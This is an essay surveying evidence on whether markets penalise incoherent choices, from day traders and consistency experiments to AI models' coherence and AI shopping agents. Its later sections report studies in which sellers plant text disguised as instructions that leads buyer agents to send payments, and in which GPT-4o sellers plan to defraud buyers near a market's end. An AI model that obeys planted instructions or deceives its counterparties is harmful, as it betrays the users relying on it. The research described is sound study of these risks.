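But among people who had already day traded on 50 days or more, a losing record made little difference to whether they kept trading. Of those who were behind, 95.3% day traded again in the next 12 months, compared with 96.4% of those who were ahead. In an average month of the study, only 9% of people with at least 400 days' experience had made money overall.

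In India, 28% to 40% of the people who trade in one quarter don't trade in the next, according to a SEBI press release reprinted in TaxGuru's *SEBI Studies Retail Equity Derivatives Trading Trends FY25-FY26* (2026). Of those who stopped, 86% to 89% had just had a losing quarter, compared with about 85% of all traders' quarters. If a third of traders stop after a given quarter, these figures imply that about 34% of losers and about 27% of winners stop. Losing makes people somewhat more likely to leave, but most losers stay for another quarter.

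The futures and options traders who lost most were among the least likely to leave. Outlook Money's *The Longer You Trade F&O, The More Likely You Are To Lose* reports that about 88% of those who had lost more than ₹1 million between April 2021 and March 2024 traded again in the next two years, the same share as among those who had made more than ₹1 million. Among people whose gains or losses were under ₹100,000, only 53% to 55% traded again.

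Rachana Baid, dean of NISM, an Indian training institute that SEBI founded, argues in the institute's *The minds inside a derivatives account* (2026) that big losers stay because of the sunk cost fallacy, as leaving would make the loss permanent. A simpler explanation is that anyone who wins or loses a million rupees must trade a lot, and people who trade a lot are less likely to stop. SEBI's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

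### Do those who stay get better?

Day traders in Brazil seem to get worse with practice. In *Day trading for a living?*, Fernando Chague, Rodrigo De-Losso and Bruno Giovannetti followed everyone who began day trading futures on the main Brazilian share index between 2013 and 2015 (19,646 people, according to LeCompte's *Day Trading a Bust?*). Only 1,551 of them, about 8%, lasted more than 300 days. Of those, 97% lost money and only 0.4% earned more than a bank teller. The most successful averaged $310 a day, but with daily swings of around $2,560.

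By contrast, roughly 30% of people who traded for a single day made a profit, according to Finance Magnates. The Motley Fool's *Tempted by day trading?* (2019) concluded that people got worse at trading the more they traded.

A trader who loses on average becomes more likely to be behind overall the longer he trades, even if his skill doesn't change. Suppose he loses $10 a day on average, and his results typically vary by $100 either way. He makes a profit on about 46% of days. Over 300 days he should expect to lose $3,000, and luck will typically move the total by only about $1,700, so his chance of being ahead is about 4%. In India, the share of losers rises from 91% among people with one year of trading to 96.5% among those with four. This may have the same cause if SEBI adds up each person's results over those years.

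Comparing traders' results within the same year avoids this problem. In the year to March 2026, 87.8% of India's new traders lost money, as did 87.7% of those who had traded in an earlier year. If practice improved trading, or if the worst traders tended to leave, a smaller share of the experienced group should have lost money. The experienced traders also traded larger amounts, so their average loss was more than twice that of the new traders.

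Other researchers, Seru, Shumway and Stoffman (2010), found some learning in nine years of individual investors' records, which they analyzed in *Learning by Trading*. Some people became better at trading, while others discovered that they were bad at it and stopped. People quitting accounted for a substantial part of what looked like learning, so earlier researchers who ignored them had greatly overestimated how quickly investors improve.

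If half of 100 beginners lose 10% a year and the other half lose 2%, their average loss is 6%. If 40 of the worse traders quit after a year, the average loss among the remaining 60 falls to 3.3%, although nobody has improved.

A few people do have lasting skill. *The cross-section of speculator skill* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2014) ranked Taiwan's day traders by their results in one year and followed them into the next. The top 500 earned 0.38% a day after fees in the second year, but fewer than 1% of day traders could reliably make a profit.

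### Why the losers don't run out

Some economists think beginners trade to find out whether they have talent, which would make their early losses a sensible investment. Barber and colleagues test this idea with an example. Suppose 21 people start trading each year. Twenty have no skill, lose $1 each and quit after a year. The other is skilled and earns $1 a year for ten years.

After ten years of this, the market always contains 20 unskilled traders and 10 skilled ones. The unskilled traders leave quickly, but they still make up two thirds of the market because new ones keep arriving. As a group, the 30 traders lose $10 a year, so each newcomer loses about 48 cents on average over a lifetime of trading. Beginners who knew this, and had no special reason to think they were talented, wouldn't start unless they enjoyed trading.

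If people took up day trading as a rational way to test their talent, day traders as a group should at least break even. In Taiwan they lost money after costs in each of the 15 years studied. The beginners therefore either overestimated their likely profits or wanted something other than money.

In India, too, millions of futures and options traders left and millions joined over the four years to March 2025, but about 90% to 92% of traders lost money in each of those years. About 4.3 million people traded futures or options for the first time in the year to March 2024.

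The following year was the first since at least 2016 in which more people left than joined. About 4.6 million of the previous year's traders stayed away, and only 2.1 million people started trading. The regulator had limited weekly options and raised the minimum size of contracts, and the government had raised a tax on trades. Patankar and Rath warn that the timing doesn't prove that these measures caused the fall. Making trading more expensive can also backfire. Agarwal, Ghosh and colleagues found in *Animal Spirits on Steroids* (2025) that when costs went up, Indian traders switched to options they could still afford and did worse.

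#### How fast is this compared with the theory?

In the rain-ticket example, Bob's wealth relative to Ann's halved about every 34 days. Taiwan's individual investors lost only 3.8 percentage points a year, and at that rate a portfolio would take about 18 years to fall to half of what it would otherwise have been.

Day traders can lose their money faster. Those who ranked lowest in one year lost 0.29% a day after fees in the next. At that rate, someone who traded a whole account every day would lose half of it in about 240 trading days, or roughly a year. Since most day traders quit within two years, many probably leave before their losses ruin them.

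But the theory is about shares of wealth, and individuals' share of the market hasn't been falling in India. They lost about ₹3.85 trillion in the five years to March 2026, yet their share of trading in index options rose from 33% to 38%. Traders in Blume and Easley's model have only their starting wealth and their gains or losses, while many Indian traders presumably also have income from jobs. Money from outside the market can let people who lose money keep trading indefinitely, as Friedman acknowledged it could for firms.

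### What are the losses made of?

Some of traders' losses are trading costs, which are the same for people with perfectly coherent preferences as for anyone else. Indian traders paid about ₹249 billion in brokerage, taxes and other charges in the latest year, a little over a quarter of their net loss. The share who lost money was 82.1% before these charges and 87.7% after. In Taiwan, fees accounted for about 60% of what the lowest-ranked day traders lost.

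False beliefs explain another part. In a 2025 field experiment by Matthew Brown, Nick Grasley and Mariana Guido, the average frequent sports bettor expected to break even but lost 7.5 cents of every dollar staked. The bettors' self-control problems mattered less than their optimism. Experience may not correct such optimism if people credit their wins to skill and blame their losses on bad luck, as in a model by Simon Gervais and Terrance Odean. Someone who learns this way can still have coherent beliefs on any given day.

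Some people may accept trading losses because they enjoy trading. Barber and colleagues cite research on a German broker's customers, which found that those who said they enjoyed investing or gambling traded about twice as much as the others. When Taiwan introduced a national lottery, individual investors traded fewer shares, which suggests that some of them had been using the stock market as a lottery.

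Incoherence is harder to find in these records, and the best candidate is a taste for long shots. In SEBI's second study, 93% of the sampled traders only bought options, and about 90% of these buyers lost money. Baid thinks they overweighted small probabilities, which would break the independence axiom. But people who overestimate how often options pay out, or who like the thrill, would buy the same options.

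The share of traders who made money is also a poor measure of who traded wisely. Only about 44% of people who mainly sold options lost money, but those who did lost an average of ₹5.2 million, compared with ₹130,000 for buyers who lost, according to *Win Rate, Capital, Experience*, a summary on an Indian traders' forum. The sample of about 5,000 traders included few sellers, so these figures are rough.

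### Does experience make choices more consistent?

Experiments can test this more directly than trading records. In an experiment at a sports-card show, reported in 2003, the economist John List gave people one of two collectibles of similar value, chosen at random, and offered to swap it for the other. If people's preferences didn't depend on which one they were given, about half should have swapped. Only 23% of ordinary visitors did, compared with 45% of professional dealers. Visitors who often traded cards swapped about as much as the dealers, while those with little experience hardly swapped at all.

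Experienced traders might be people who never had the bias, since those who are reluctant to part with their possessions make poor dealers. List tested this explanation and concluded that trading itself did much to remove the bias. So this market, at least, seems to have made people more consistent without driving anyone out.

Michael Haigh and List found the opposite in 2005, when they compared students with professional traders from the Chicago Board of Trade. In each round, people could bet up to 100 units, with a one in three chance of winning two and a half times their stake and a two in three chance of losing it. Some chose their stake and saw the result every round, while others chose a stake for three rounds at a time and saw only the combined result.

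The bet makes money on average, but it loses two rounds in three. Over three rounds with equal stakes it loses only 30% of the time, because one win outweighs two losses. People who hate losses should therefore find it more attractive when they see only the combined result of three rounds. The students staked about 62 units when they saw combined results and 51 when they saw every round. The professionals staked about 75 and 45, so the presentation affected them much more.

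The difference may lie in what each mistake costs. A dealer who won't sell his cards can't earn a living, so he has a strong reason to change. A trader who bets too little because he checks his results too often earns less than he could, but no rival takes money from him, and he may never notice the missed profit.

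## Do people who choose more consistently end up richer?

Traders' and shoppers' records show who lost money, but rarely whether the losers were incoherent. Researchers can also look for a market penalty by measuring people's consistency directly and comparing it with their wealth. *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) did this in the Netherlands and found that households were richer when a more consistent person ran their finances.

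### Scoring consistency from 0 to 1

The researchers recruited 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population. Each made 25 decisions online, dividing points between two accounts. Only one account would pay out, and each had an equal chance. The terms varied by round. One round might allow 100 points in the first account, 50 in the second, or a mixture. At the end, a computer picked one round and paid 25 euro cents a point.

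Suppose a woman in that round puts 20 points in the first account and 40 in the second. When the terms are later reversed, she puts 40 in the first and 20 in the second. Each time, the other allocation would have cost only 80% of her budget, so her choices break GARP, as the bread and milk purchases did.

By Afriat's measure, she wastes a fifth of her budget. Her efficiency index is the share that remains, 0.8. A score of 1 means a person's choices never conflicted.

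The Dutch participants averaged 0.881 for consistency, so they wasted about 12% of their budgets, compared with about 2% for the American grocery shoppers. People on high incomes scored 3.3 percentage points higher than those on low incomes, and the most educated scored 2.6 points higher than the least educated. Older people scored about five points lower than those under 35.

Someone can score a perfect 1 and still choose badly, for example by putting everything in the first account every time, even in rounds where the second offers twice as many points for the same money. Choi and colleagues therefore calculated a stricter score that also penalises people for favouring the more expensive account. The average was lower, at 0.733, but the stricter score did not help to predict wealth once they controlled for the ordinary one.

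### How large is the wealth gap?

The main comparison covered 517 households with positive wealth, excluding pensions, in which the person who handled the finances was at least 35. Among households with similar incomes, education, occupations and family structures, a consistency score one standard deviation higher (about 0.13) went with 18% more wealth. Other versions of the comparison gave 15% to 19%.

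Median wealth was €93,000, so an 18% gap is about €17,000. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 33%. The gap was about €13,500 when estimated in euros instead of percentages, and was only marginally significant.

They then tested whether some hidden difference between households, such as better-paid careers, explained the gap. If it did, the gap should shrink when they added measures related to that difference. It barely changed when they added earlier years' income, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness or how long people expected to live. Leaving education out raised the gap only from 18% to 19%.

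Ability made more difference. Some participants had taken a three-question test in which the obvious answer to each question is wrong. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents, not 10. Each extra correct answer was associated with about 12% more wealth, and controlling for test scores reduced the wealth gap associated with consistency to about 16%.

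A fuller intelligence test might further reduce the link between consistency and wealth. Only 467 of the 1,182 participants had taken the short test, and the researchers assigned the average score to everyone else. All their measures together explained only about 18% of the variation in wealth, so differences they did not measure could account for much of the rest.

The index is also noisy. In a different experiment, another research team had estimated how often members of the same panel chose at random. Among the 624 people who took part in both, the correlation between the two measures was only 0.18. Each measure still predicted wealth when both were included in the same analysis. Random noise in the index would make the measured wealth gap smaller than the true one, so noise alone is unlikely to have created the gap.

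### Are the same people consistent in the shop?

If sellers were taking money from inconsistent customers, people's consistency scores in an experiment should be related to how they shop. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. The researchers identified 6,144 people who had bought both meat and vegetables every month for two years, and 1,055 of them took part in an experiment much like the Dutch one.

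The average score was 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, but the correlation between a person's two scores was −0.011, practically zero. Three other measures of inconsistency, including the money pump index, gave the same result.

Noise may explain part of this. A shopper's score for one pair of years correlated at only 0.11 to 0.19 with her score for a different pair, so the supermarket score is not a reliable measure of anything lasting. It is also easier to score well by chance in the supermarket, where random purchases would have averaged 0.847, than in the experiment, where random choices would have averaged 0.635. Chen and colleagues tested whether each person's choices were more consistent than a random reshuffling of them would be. About 77% of people passed in the experiment, but only 23% passed in the supermarket.

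Noise probably doesn't fully explain why the study detected no correlation between the two scores. If one underlying ability determined both, the observed correlation would be about the square root of the product of their reliabilities. The supermarket score's reliability is about 0.15. For the experiment, a rough guide is 0.41, the correlation that Chen and colleagues found, in a second group of 302 people, between this task and one about sharing money with a stranger. Those reliabilities imply a correlation of about 0.25 (√(0.15 × 0.41)), which a sample of 1,055 people would easily have revealed. A weak link could still have gone undetected.

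So the Dutch score probably reveals little about how well people buy food. It may reveal more about unfamiliar financial decisions, which are more like the experiment. In China, though, families with higher incomes did not score significantly higher on the ordinary index, either in the experiment or in the shop. They scored higher only on a stricter measure like the Dutch one.

The Chinese results also suggest that practice improves consistency. People who shopped more often were more consistent in the supermarket, and average consistency in the experiment rose from 0.967 in the first half of the choices to 0.981 in the second. Wealth could therefore lead to consistency, because people with savings get more practice at dividing money between risky assets. The Dutch researchers measured each person's consistency only once, so they can't show whether consistency came before wealth.

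### Incoherence compared with other mistakes

Inconsistent people may also make other mistakes that cost them more. Stango and Zinman (2019), in *We are all Behavioral, More or Less*, measured 17 biases in 845 Americans twice, about three years apart. The biases included inconsistency in the Dutch researchers' task, overconfidence, limited attention, poor memory and mistakes about compound interest. People with one standard deviation more biases scored 22% to 30% lower on an objective measure of their finances, even after adjusting for cognitive skills, personality and patience.

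Seven of the biases concerned preferences, including inconsistent choices and loss aversion, and these did not explain the result. Biases in beliefs, attention and memory are therefore more likely to explain it. This fits the evidence from gyms, credit cards and subscriptions, where firms profited mainly from customers' wrong forecasts and forgetfulness.

The result is weaker evidence about inconsistency alone. People with better cognitive skills tend to be more loss-averse, so combining loss aversion with inconsistency could hide harm from inconsistency. Using the same data, Stango and Zinman (2020) later replaced the simple count with eight groups of related traits, which were strongly associated with people's finances and well-being. One group combined inconsistent or plainly inferior choices with poor memory. Stango and Zinman suggest that people with poor memories may learn less from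 bad choices and so keep making them. People with low consistency scores could then be the ones who forget to cancel subscriptions, even if sellers never exploit the inconsistency itself.

Berg and colleagues surveyed male economists and found a different pattern for beliefs. They told the men that 5% of men in their fifties test positive for prostate cancer and that 2.5% have it, so the chance that a man who tests positive has cancer must be half the chance that a man with cancer tests positive. Only 24 of the economists gave answers that fitted this exactly.

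When the 24 estimated how many men get prostate cancer and how many die of it, they were typically wrong by a factor of about 3.5, compared with about 2.5 for the others, though the difference could be due to chance. Consistency also did not predict whether a man had taken the test himself, but a doctor's influence did.

The survey did not measure wealth, so it does not contradict the Dutch finding. But it weakens the assumption that consistency is a sign of good judgement, since an economist can work out that one probability must be half of another without knowing what either one is.

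### How much of the gap could be exploitation?

Choi and colleagues say they test consistency partly because a dealer could take unlimited money from someone with circular preferences. But they did not look for such dealers, and they attribute the wealth gap to differences in decision-making ability.

Money pumps probably explain almost none of this gap. If a household spent $2,000 a month and a dealer took the grocery shoppers' 2% from all of it, he would collect about $14,000 over thirty years, which is about the size of the gap. But he would have to be involved in every purchase, keep rivals away and never be noticed, and nobody has documented such a dealer in an ordinary market.

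Hidden charges could explain more of the Dutch gap. Over thirty years, card fees and insurance loyalty penalties like those in the United States and Britain could add up to several thousand euros, a substantial part of the €17,000. But they would explain the gap only if the less consistent households were the ones paying them. The study has no record of fees, and the supermarket evidence gives little reason to assume that people who are inconsistent in an experiment are also careless customers.

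In the Dutch data, a consistency score one standard deviation higher went with a 4.7-percentage-point higher chance of owning a home, a larger share of wealth in housing, and a smaller share in current and savings accounts. Dutch homeowners could deduct mortgage interest from their taxable income and paid little tax on the benefit of living in their own home, so the researchers think buying was often the better decision.

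A renter who misses this tax break is poorer, but nobody has exploited an inconsistency in her choices. Banks profit from money left in low-interest accounts, but they would profit just as much from a coherent customer who had never looked into the alternatives. Wealth may also lead to home ownership, since buyers usually need savings or help from their parents. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from missed opportunities and from advantages, such as ability, that tend to go with consistency.

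## How consistent are AI models, and have AI agents been exploited?

Choi and colleagues could ask each of their Dutch participants for only 25 decisions, but a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer thousands of questions. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that consistency tests also need no answer key, because they only compare a model's answers with each other. An AI agent is a model that also acts for its user, for instance by searching, negotiating or buying, so its inconsistencies could cost someone money.

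### Choices among goods and gambles

GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, did very well on an early test of consistency. In 2023 Chen and others had it divide budgets between two options in tasks about risk, time, sharing and food. Andrews reports that its average efficiency index was above 0.997 in all four, compared with 0.881 for the Dutch panel. But with only two goods and a limited number of budgets, the tasks gave the model few chances to make inconsistent choices. Andrews also cites a 2025 finding by Wen that models satisfied GARP much less often when told to play a role, such as a biotechnology expert. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that models can look rational in some narrow areas and fragile in others.

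Transitivity is harder to test because a model may answer the same question differently each time, so an apparent cycle could be noise. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) allowed for this in tests of ten versions of Llama, Meta's family of models. The models generally satisfied transitivity, and the exceptions all came from versions trained to chat or follow instructions.

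A later study, *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), used a stricter standard. Suppose a model picks A over B 80% of the time, and B over C 70% of the time. If it had a single ranking plus random error, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. The study found significant departures from this pattern in every combination of model and dataset tested, and no single ranking with random error could explain them. The models behaved more as if they had several rankings at once, like the board whose members disagree about three plans.

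A model can fail the test without being open to a money pump. If it picks A over C 60% of the time, it fails, but it still usually prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, so its preferences don't form a cycle.

Andrews reports that Tak and colleagues found widespread violations of all the expected-utility axioms in 2026, but fewer when models reasoned more before answering. He also reports that in *Utility Engineering* (2025), which asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, larger models largely satisfied the axioms. That study assumed a single ranking plus noise, an assumption that the stricter transitivity test rejected. Both results can hold if large models are mostly consistent but have a few stable contradictions.

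### Probabilities that don't add up

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) looks for Dutch books against AI agents by checking whether they follow three rules. An agent should give the same event the same probability however the question describes it, never rate a narrow event as more likely than a wider one that includes it, and give an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 100%. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) reports that ChatGPT initially failed to recognise when two statements meant the same thing, which left it open to a Dutch book.

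*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) added checks on conditional forecasts. Suppose a model gives a party a 50% chance of winning an election, a 60% chance of cutting taxes if it wins, and a 40% chance of doing both. The last figure should be 30%, the product of the first two. A dealer could sell the model a ticket that pays $1 if both happen for 40 cents, and cover it for 30 cents with bets at the model's other two prices, making 10 cents whatever happened. Andrews reports that the researchers found substantial violations even in models that reason at length, and that the more consistent models forecast more accurately.

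In the most thorough current test, *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) gave 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, 100 cases, each showing a share's daily returns over the past 60 days. For each case, they asked 14 questions about the chance that the next day's return would fall within certain ranges. They asked each question in a separate conversation, as if it came from a different user.

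In one case, a model gave a 40% chance to a small fall, a 38.33% chance to a small rise, and an 81.67% chance to one or the other. If each forecast were the price of a ticket paying $1 when the event happened, a dealer could buy the first two tickets from the model for 78.33 cents and sell it the third for 81.67 cents, making a certain profit of 3.34 cents. Andrews and Sarkar divide this profit by the tickets' total possible payout, $3, to get a score of about 1.1%. The score also measures how far the forecasts are from being coherent, since changing each by at most about 1.1 percentage points would make them so.

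By this measure, the man who gave rain and no rain a 60% chance each would score 10%. The most coherent model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, averaged 0.2%, and the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, averaged 20%. The models differed much less in accuracy, but the more coherent ones tended to be more accurate. Among the economists whom Berg and colleagues surveyed, the more coherent did not tend to be more accurate.

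Random variation explains little of this incoherence. GPT-OSS-120B answered 95% of the questions the same way all five times. Its answers became almost perfectly coherent when the researchers put all 14 questions in one message, so it could make them fit together but did not when it saw one question at a time.

Irrelevant remarks made the model less coherent. Its incoherence score rose when the person asking mentioned having had coffee that morning, or that a phone's battery was at 70%. The largest increases, up to about tenfold, came when the person expressed optimism, or admitted knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. A remark like that can easily produce a Dutch book, because it may pull the model's estimates for both an event and its opposite towards 70%.

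### Choosing one way and pricing another

People who reverse their preferences choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. AI models do something similar when they judge what a customer would want. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models short descriptions of customers looking for flights, apartments or hotel rooms, and asked in two ways what the customers would prefer.

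Suppose flight A costs $300 and flight B costs $270. Asked about each flight separately, a model estimates that a customer would pay up to $400 for A and $350 for B. That makes A the better deal, since it would leave her $100 better off and B only $80. Asked to compare the two directly, the model estimates that B's price could rise by $15 before she stopped preferring it, which makes B the better deal.

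The two methods gave significantly different answers in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model, but they rarely disagreed about which offer was better. Claude Opus 4.8 clearly reversed itself in six of 48 comparisons, and GPT-5.5 in one. The set of dollar values that best fitted all of a model's answers typically differed from those answers by 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, but by 19% to 45% for hotels.

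In this test, Ford and colleagues assume that a customer's gain is what an item is worth to her minus its price, but a consistent customer on a tight budget might not fit that. They also didn't put the questions to people, so the study can't show whether the models contradict themselves more than the customers would.

### What is a seller's sentence worth?

AI shopping agents read pages that sellers and shopping sites write, and researchers have tested which parts of those pages change the agents' choices. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) gave agents a mock shopping page with eight products. The researchers made 500 versions of the page for each type of product, randomly changing the products' positions, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and adding labels such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick". The agents' purchases showed systematic biases. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*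 (2025) describes software that alters a web page before the agent sees it. Changes to prices, ratings, product order and wording shifted agents' choices in large and predictable ways.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, went further and put a price on these effects. They showed an agent two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added one sentence to the description of one of them. Then they raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. If that happened at a price 10% above the other product's, the sentence was worth 10%. They ran 113,472 trials with seven models, using pairs of headphones and of coffee machines. These are some of the results for headphones:

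| Sentence added to one product | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a few are left in stock | 1.6% | 0 | 0 |
| It is the best-selling model, with over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| Audio experts recommend it | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| 9 out of 10 buyers keep it (the other product's says that 1 in 10 returns it) | 22.3% | 7.6% | 0 |

Only the last row is a clear case of incoherence. Its two sentences state the same fact, because if nine buyers in ten keep the headphones, one in ten returns them. Yet GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would pay about $29 more for a $130 pair when told how many buyers keep them instead of how many return them.

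The claims about sales and experts could be useful information, because a sensible person might pay more for headphones that experts like. GPT-4o seemed to treat them that way. On a coffee machine, a recommendation from audio experts was worth almost nothing, but one from suitable experts was worth about 22%. If the claim was false, the agent's loss would come from deception. Buecheler and colleagues make a similar distinction and say that the prices alone don't show an irrational bias.

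How much extra an agent will pay for a product with a strong claim also depends on how much weight it gives to price. Amazon's Nova Micro chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when their prices differed by 10%, and it kept choosing a product with a strong claim at more than twice the price. Its user would lose money even without any deception. The model may wrongly treat a higher price as a sign of better quality, or it may hardly take price into account.

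The models' choices also depended on the order of the products, which, like the wording, is irrelevant. GPT-4o picked the product it was shown first 56% of the time. That costs the user nothing if the products are equally good and cost the same, but GPT-4o mini would pay up to 14% more for whichever came first.

These figures are rough, because each type of product had only six pairs and rephrasing the task moved some of the values by about eight percentage points. A seller might also be unable to keep the 22% premium in a real market, because a rival could write that nine out of ten buyers keep its headphones too. The agent would then have no reason to pay more for either product.

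### Agents that trade with other agents

In October 2025 Microsoft researchers published *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), which describes a simulated economy where AI agents act for both customers and businesses. Up to 100 customers look for a restaurant meal or a contractor among up to 300 businesses. Each customer's agent must find a business that meets all her requirements at the lowest price. A suitable purchase is worth twice the average price to her, and an unsuitable one is worth nothing.

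The agents were poor at comparing offers. They accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, and hardly ever the third. An agent is incoherent if it has several offers and lets their order decide its choice. But the researchers say some agents never waited for a second offer. These agents stopped searching too soon, which a coherent buyer might also do if it wrongly believed later offers would be no better. Either way, a business could gain more by answering quickly than by improving its offer.

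When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was set to do very little reasoning, which may explain part of its fall. The longer list wouldn't hurt a careful shopper with free search, who could ignore the extra 97 businesses. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the agents talked to more unsuitable businesses and then accepted an early offer from one of them.

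The researchers also let some businesses lie by inventing awards and satisfied customers, making alarming claims about competitors, or putting text in their descriptions disguised as instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, often sent all their payments to a business that had planted instructions. The invented awards and customers also influenced the two small models. These losses came from deception, since the agents would have chosen differently if they had known the truth.

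#### Sellers that lie about quality

AI sellers may start lying without being told to. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o for both sellers and buyers in a market where buyers learn a product's quality only after paying. A seller makes $4 on an honest sale of a good product and $1 on an honest sale of a bad one, but $6 by selling a bad product as a good one. The buyer then loses $4 and can respond only by leaving a bad rating.

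In this market, about 46 of 357 sales were fraudulent on average. When the researchers probed the sellers' intentions, every seller planned to cheat near the end, when ratings would no longer matter. The researchers then let sellers back their claims with an $8 deposit. A buyer could spend $1 to prove a claim false and collect the deposit, so a seller who was caught lost $2 instead of making $6. Fraudulent sales fell to 14 of 462, and buyers' total gains nearly doubled.

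The buyers in this market needn't have been incoherent. They trusted a false claim, as did the buyer of the car with the wound-back odometer. Deposits worked by making lies expensive rather than by making buyers more consistent, but in a price war, fraud was about as common with deposits as without them.

#### Buyers that reveal too much

An agent can also weaken its user's bargaining position by revealing how much the user would pay. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had one AI agent shop for headphones from another. Some buyer agents received a secret budget of between $50 and $500. Others received only a description of the customer, such as a graduate student on a tight budget or an audiophile with an expensive stereo. A third AI then read the conversation and estimated the most the customer would pay.

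When the buyer agent had a secret budget, a budget $100 higher raised the estimate by only about $21. When it had a description of its customer, the estimate rose by $100. Removing every mention of the customer's job, lifestyle and finances from the conversation only reduced that increase to $93. The buyer agent revealed information about its customer through its questions, such as whether it was worth going from $50 to $90.

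Nobody lost money in this experiment, because the sellers had fixed prices and could offer only small discounts. But a seller that knew a customer's limit could charge just below it, leaving the customer with almost none of the gain from the trade. Incoherence would not be the cause of this bargaining loss. Alavi and Nozari argue that the limit leaks because the agent plays its customer faithfully, so a more consistent agent would make the limit easier to infer.

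#### A real shop

In 2025 Anthropic let one of its Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. According to its report, *Project Vend*, employees talked the model into giving them discount codes. The model also gave some goods away and priced others below cost, and the business lost money. Most of this was weak bargaining and careless pricing, but one episode looks more like incoherence. After an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers qualified for the staff discount, the model announced that it would end discounts, but within days it was offering them again. Even then, it may have been giving in to new requests rather than acting on circular preferences.

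Experimenters have long produced bubbles and crashes in a laboratory market where people trade an asset of known value. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of market with AI models, which mostly kept the price close to the asset's true value.

### Has anyone run a money pump on an AI agent?

There seems to be no published experiment in which a dealer led an AI agent through a cycle of trades, with real or simulated money, and recorded its losses, as Chu and Chu did with people. The closest work is by Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025). Andrews says they observe that a dealer can use Dutch books and money pumps to exploit models' inconsistent probabilities and circular preferences. It is unclear from his summary whether they made any trades or only showed from the models' answers that such trades were possible.

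The other Dutch books are calculations with an imaginary bookmaker, like the dealer who follows Echenique and colleagues' grocery shoppers. Andrews and Sarkar say that nobody could trade on the forecasts they collected, and that their "profits" only measure incoherence. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) also describes their work as measurement only.

Carrying out these bets might be difficult. If a bookmaker offered GPT-OSS-120B all the bets in one conversation, its prices might add up, since it was nearly coherent when it saw all the questions together. He would probably do better to offer them in separate conversations, and he would need someone's money to be at stake in all of them.

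The headphones experiment suggests a simpler money pump. Suppose an agent owns one of two equally good pairs and would pay $20 to swap it for the pair with the more cheerful description. After the swap, the dealer exchanges the two descriptions and offers the first pair back for another $20. Nobody seems to have tested whether an agent would pay a second time, or a tenth. Buecheler and colleagues started each choice afresh, so their agents had no chance to notice that they were going in circles.

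### Are newer models harder to exploit?

In Microsoft's marketplace, more capable models were harder to deceive. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted most of the false claims, though planted instructions still had some effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Size and ability mattered more than release date, since the two small open models that fell for the claims came out in the summer of 2025, a few months after GPT-4.1.

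The same experiments show no such progress in comparing offers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was the best at ignoring lies, and the older GPT-4o both took the first offer every time in some tests. GPT-4o also handled a long list of businesses much better than GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.

The evidence on consistency is also mixed. Andrews mentions earlier work showing that later generations of models departed less from rational choice, and more reasoning seems to help. But among the 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested, the most coherent forecaster was GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025. It was more coherent than newer and more powerful models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, although Andrews and Sarkar chose it for closer study because it had looked unusually coherent in early trials. In the tests by Ford and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 reversed its preferred offer more often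 than any other model, including the much older Llama 3.3. With only 48 comparisons per model, that ranking could easily change.

Greater ability didn't protect models against misleading wording either. The cheerful sentence about returns was worth 22.3% to GPT-4o, but only 1.6% to the smaller GPT-4o mini and nothing to Llama 3.3. The shopping and marketplace experiments all used models that were at least a year old by late 2026, so they can't show how easily sellers could exploit today's strongest agents.

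## Does the evidence from people carry over to AI agents?

AI agents have only recently been able to buy things for people. Fortune (2026) reported in April that few people used them this way, and OpenAI launched a wallet for its own agents only in November. Most evidence about how markets treat incoherent choosers therefore still comes from people.

In the evidence from people, five conditions kept losses rare or small. Sellers seldom knew a customer's preferences well enough to design an offer that exploited them. Each mistake cost little. Victims who noticed a loss learned to avoid repeating it. Rivals offered better prices, and where competition failed, lawmakers sometimes stepped in.

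### What sellers can find out

A seller has to experiment on real customers to study their mistakes, and may lose some of them. With an AI agent, the seller can pay for access to the same model and privately test thousands of versions of a page on it. Buecheler and colleagues used this method to estimate the monetary value of single sentences.

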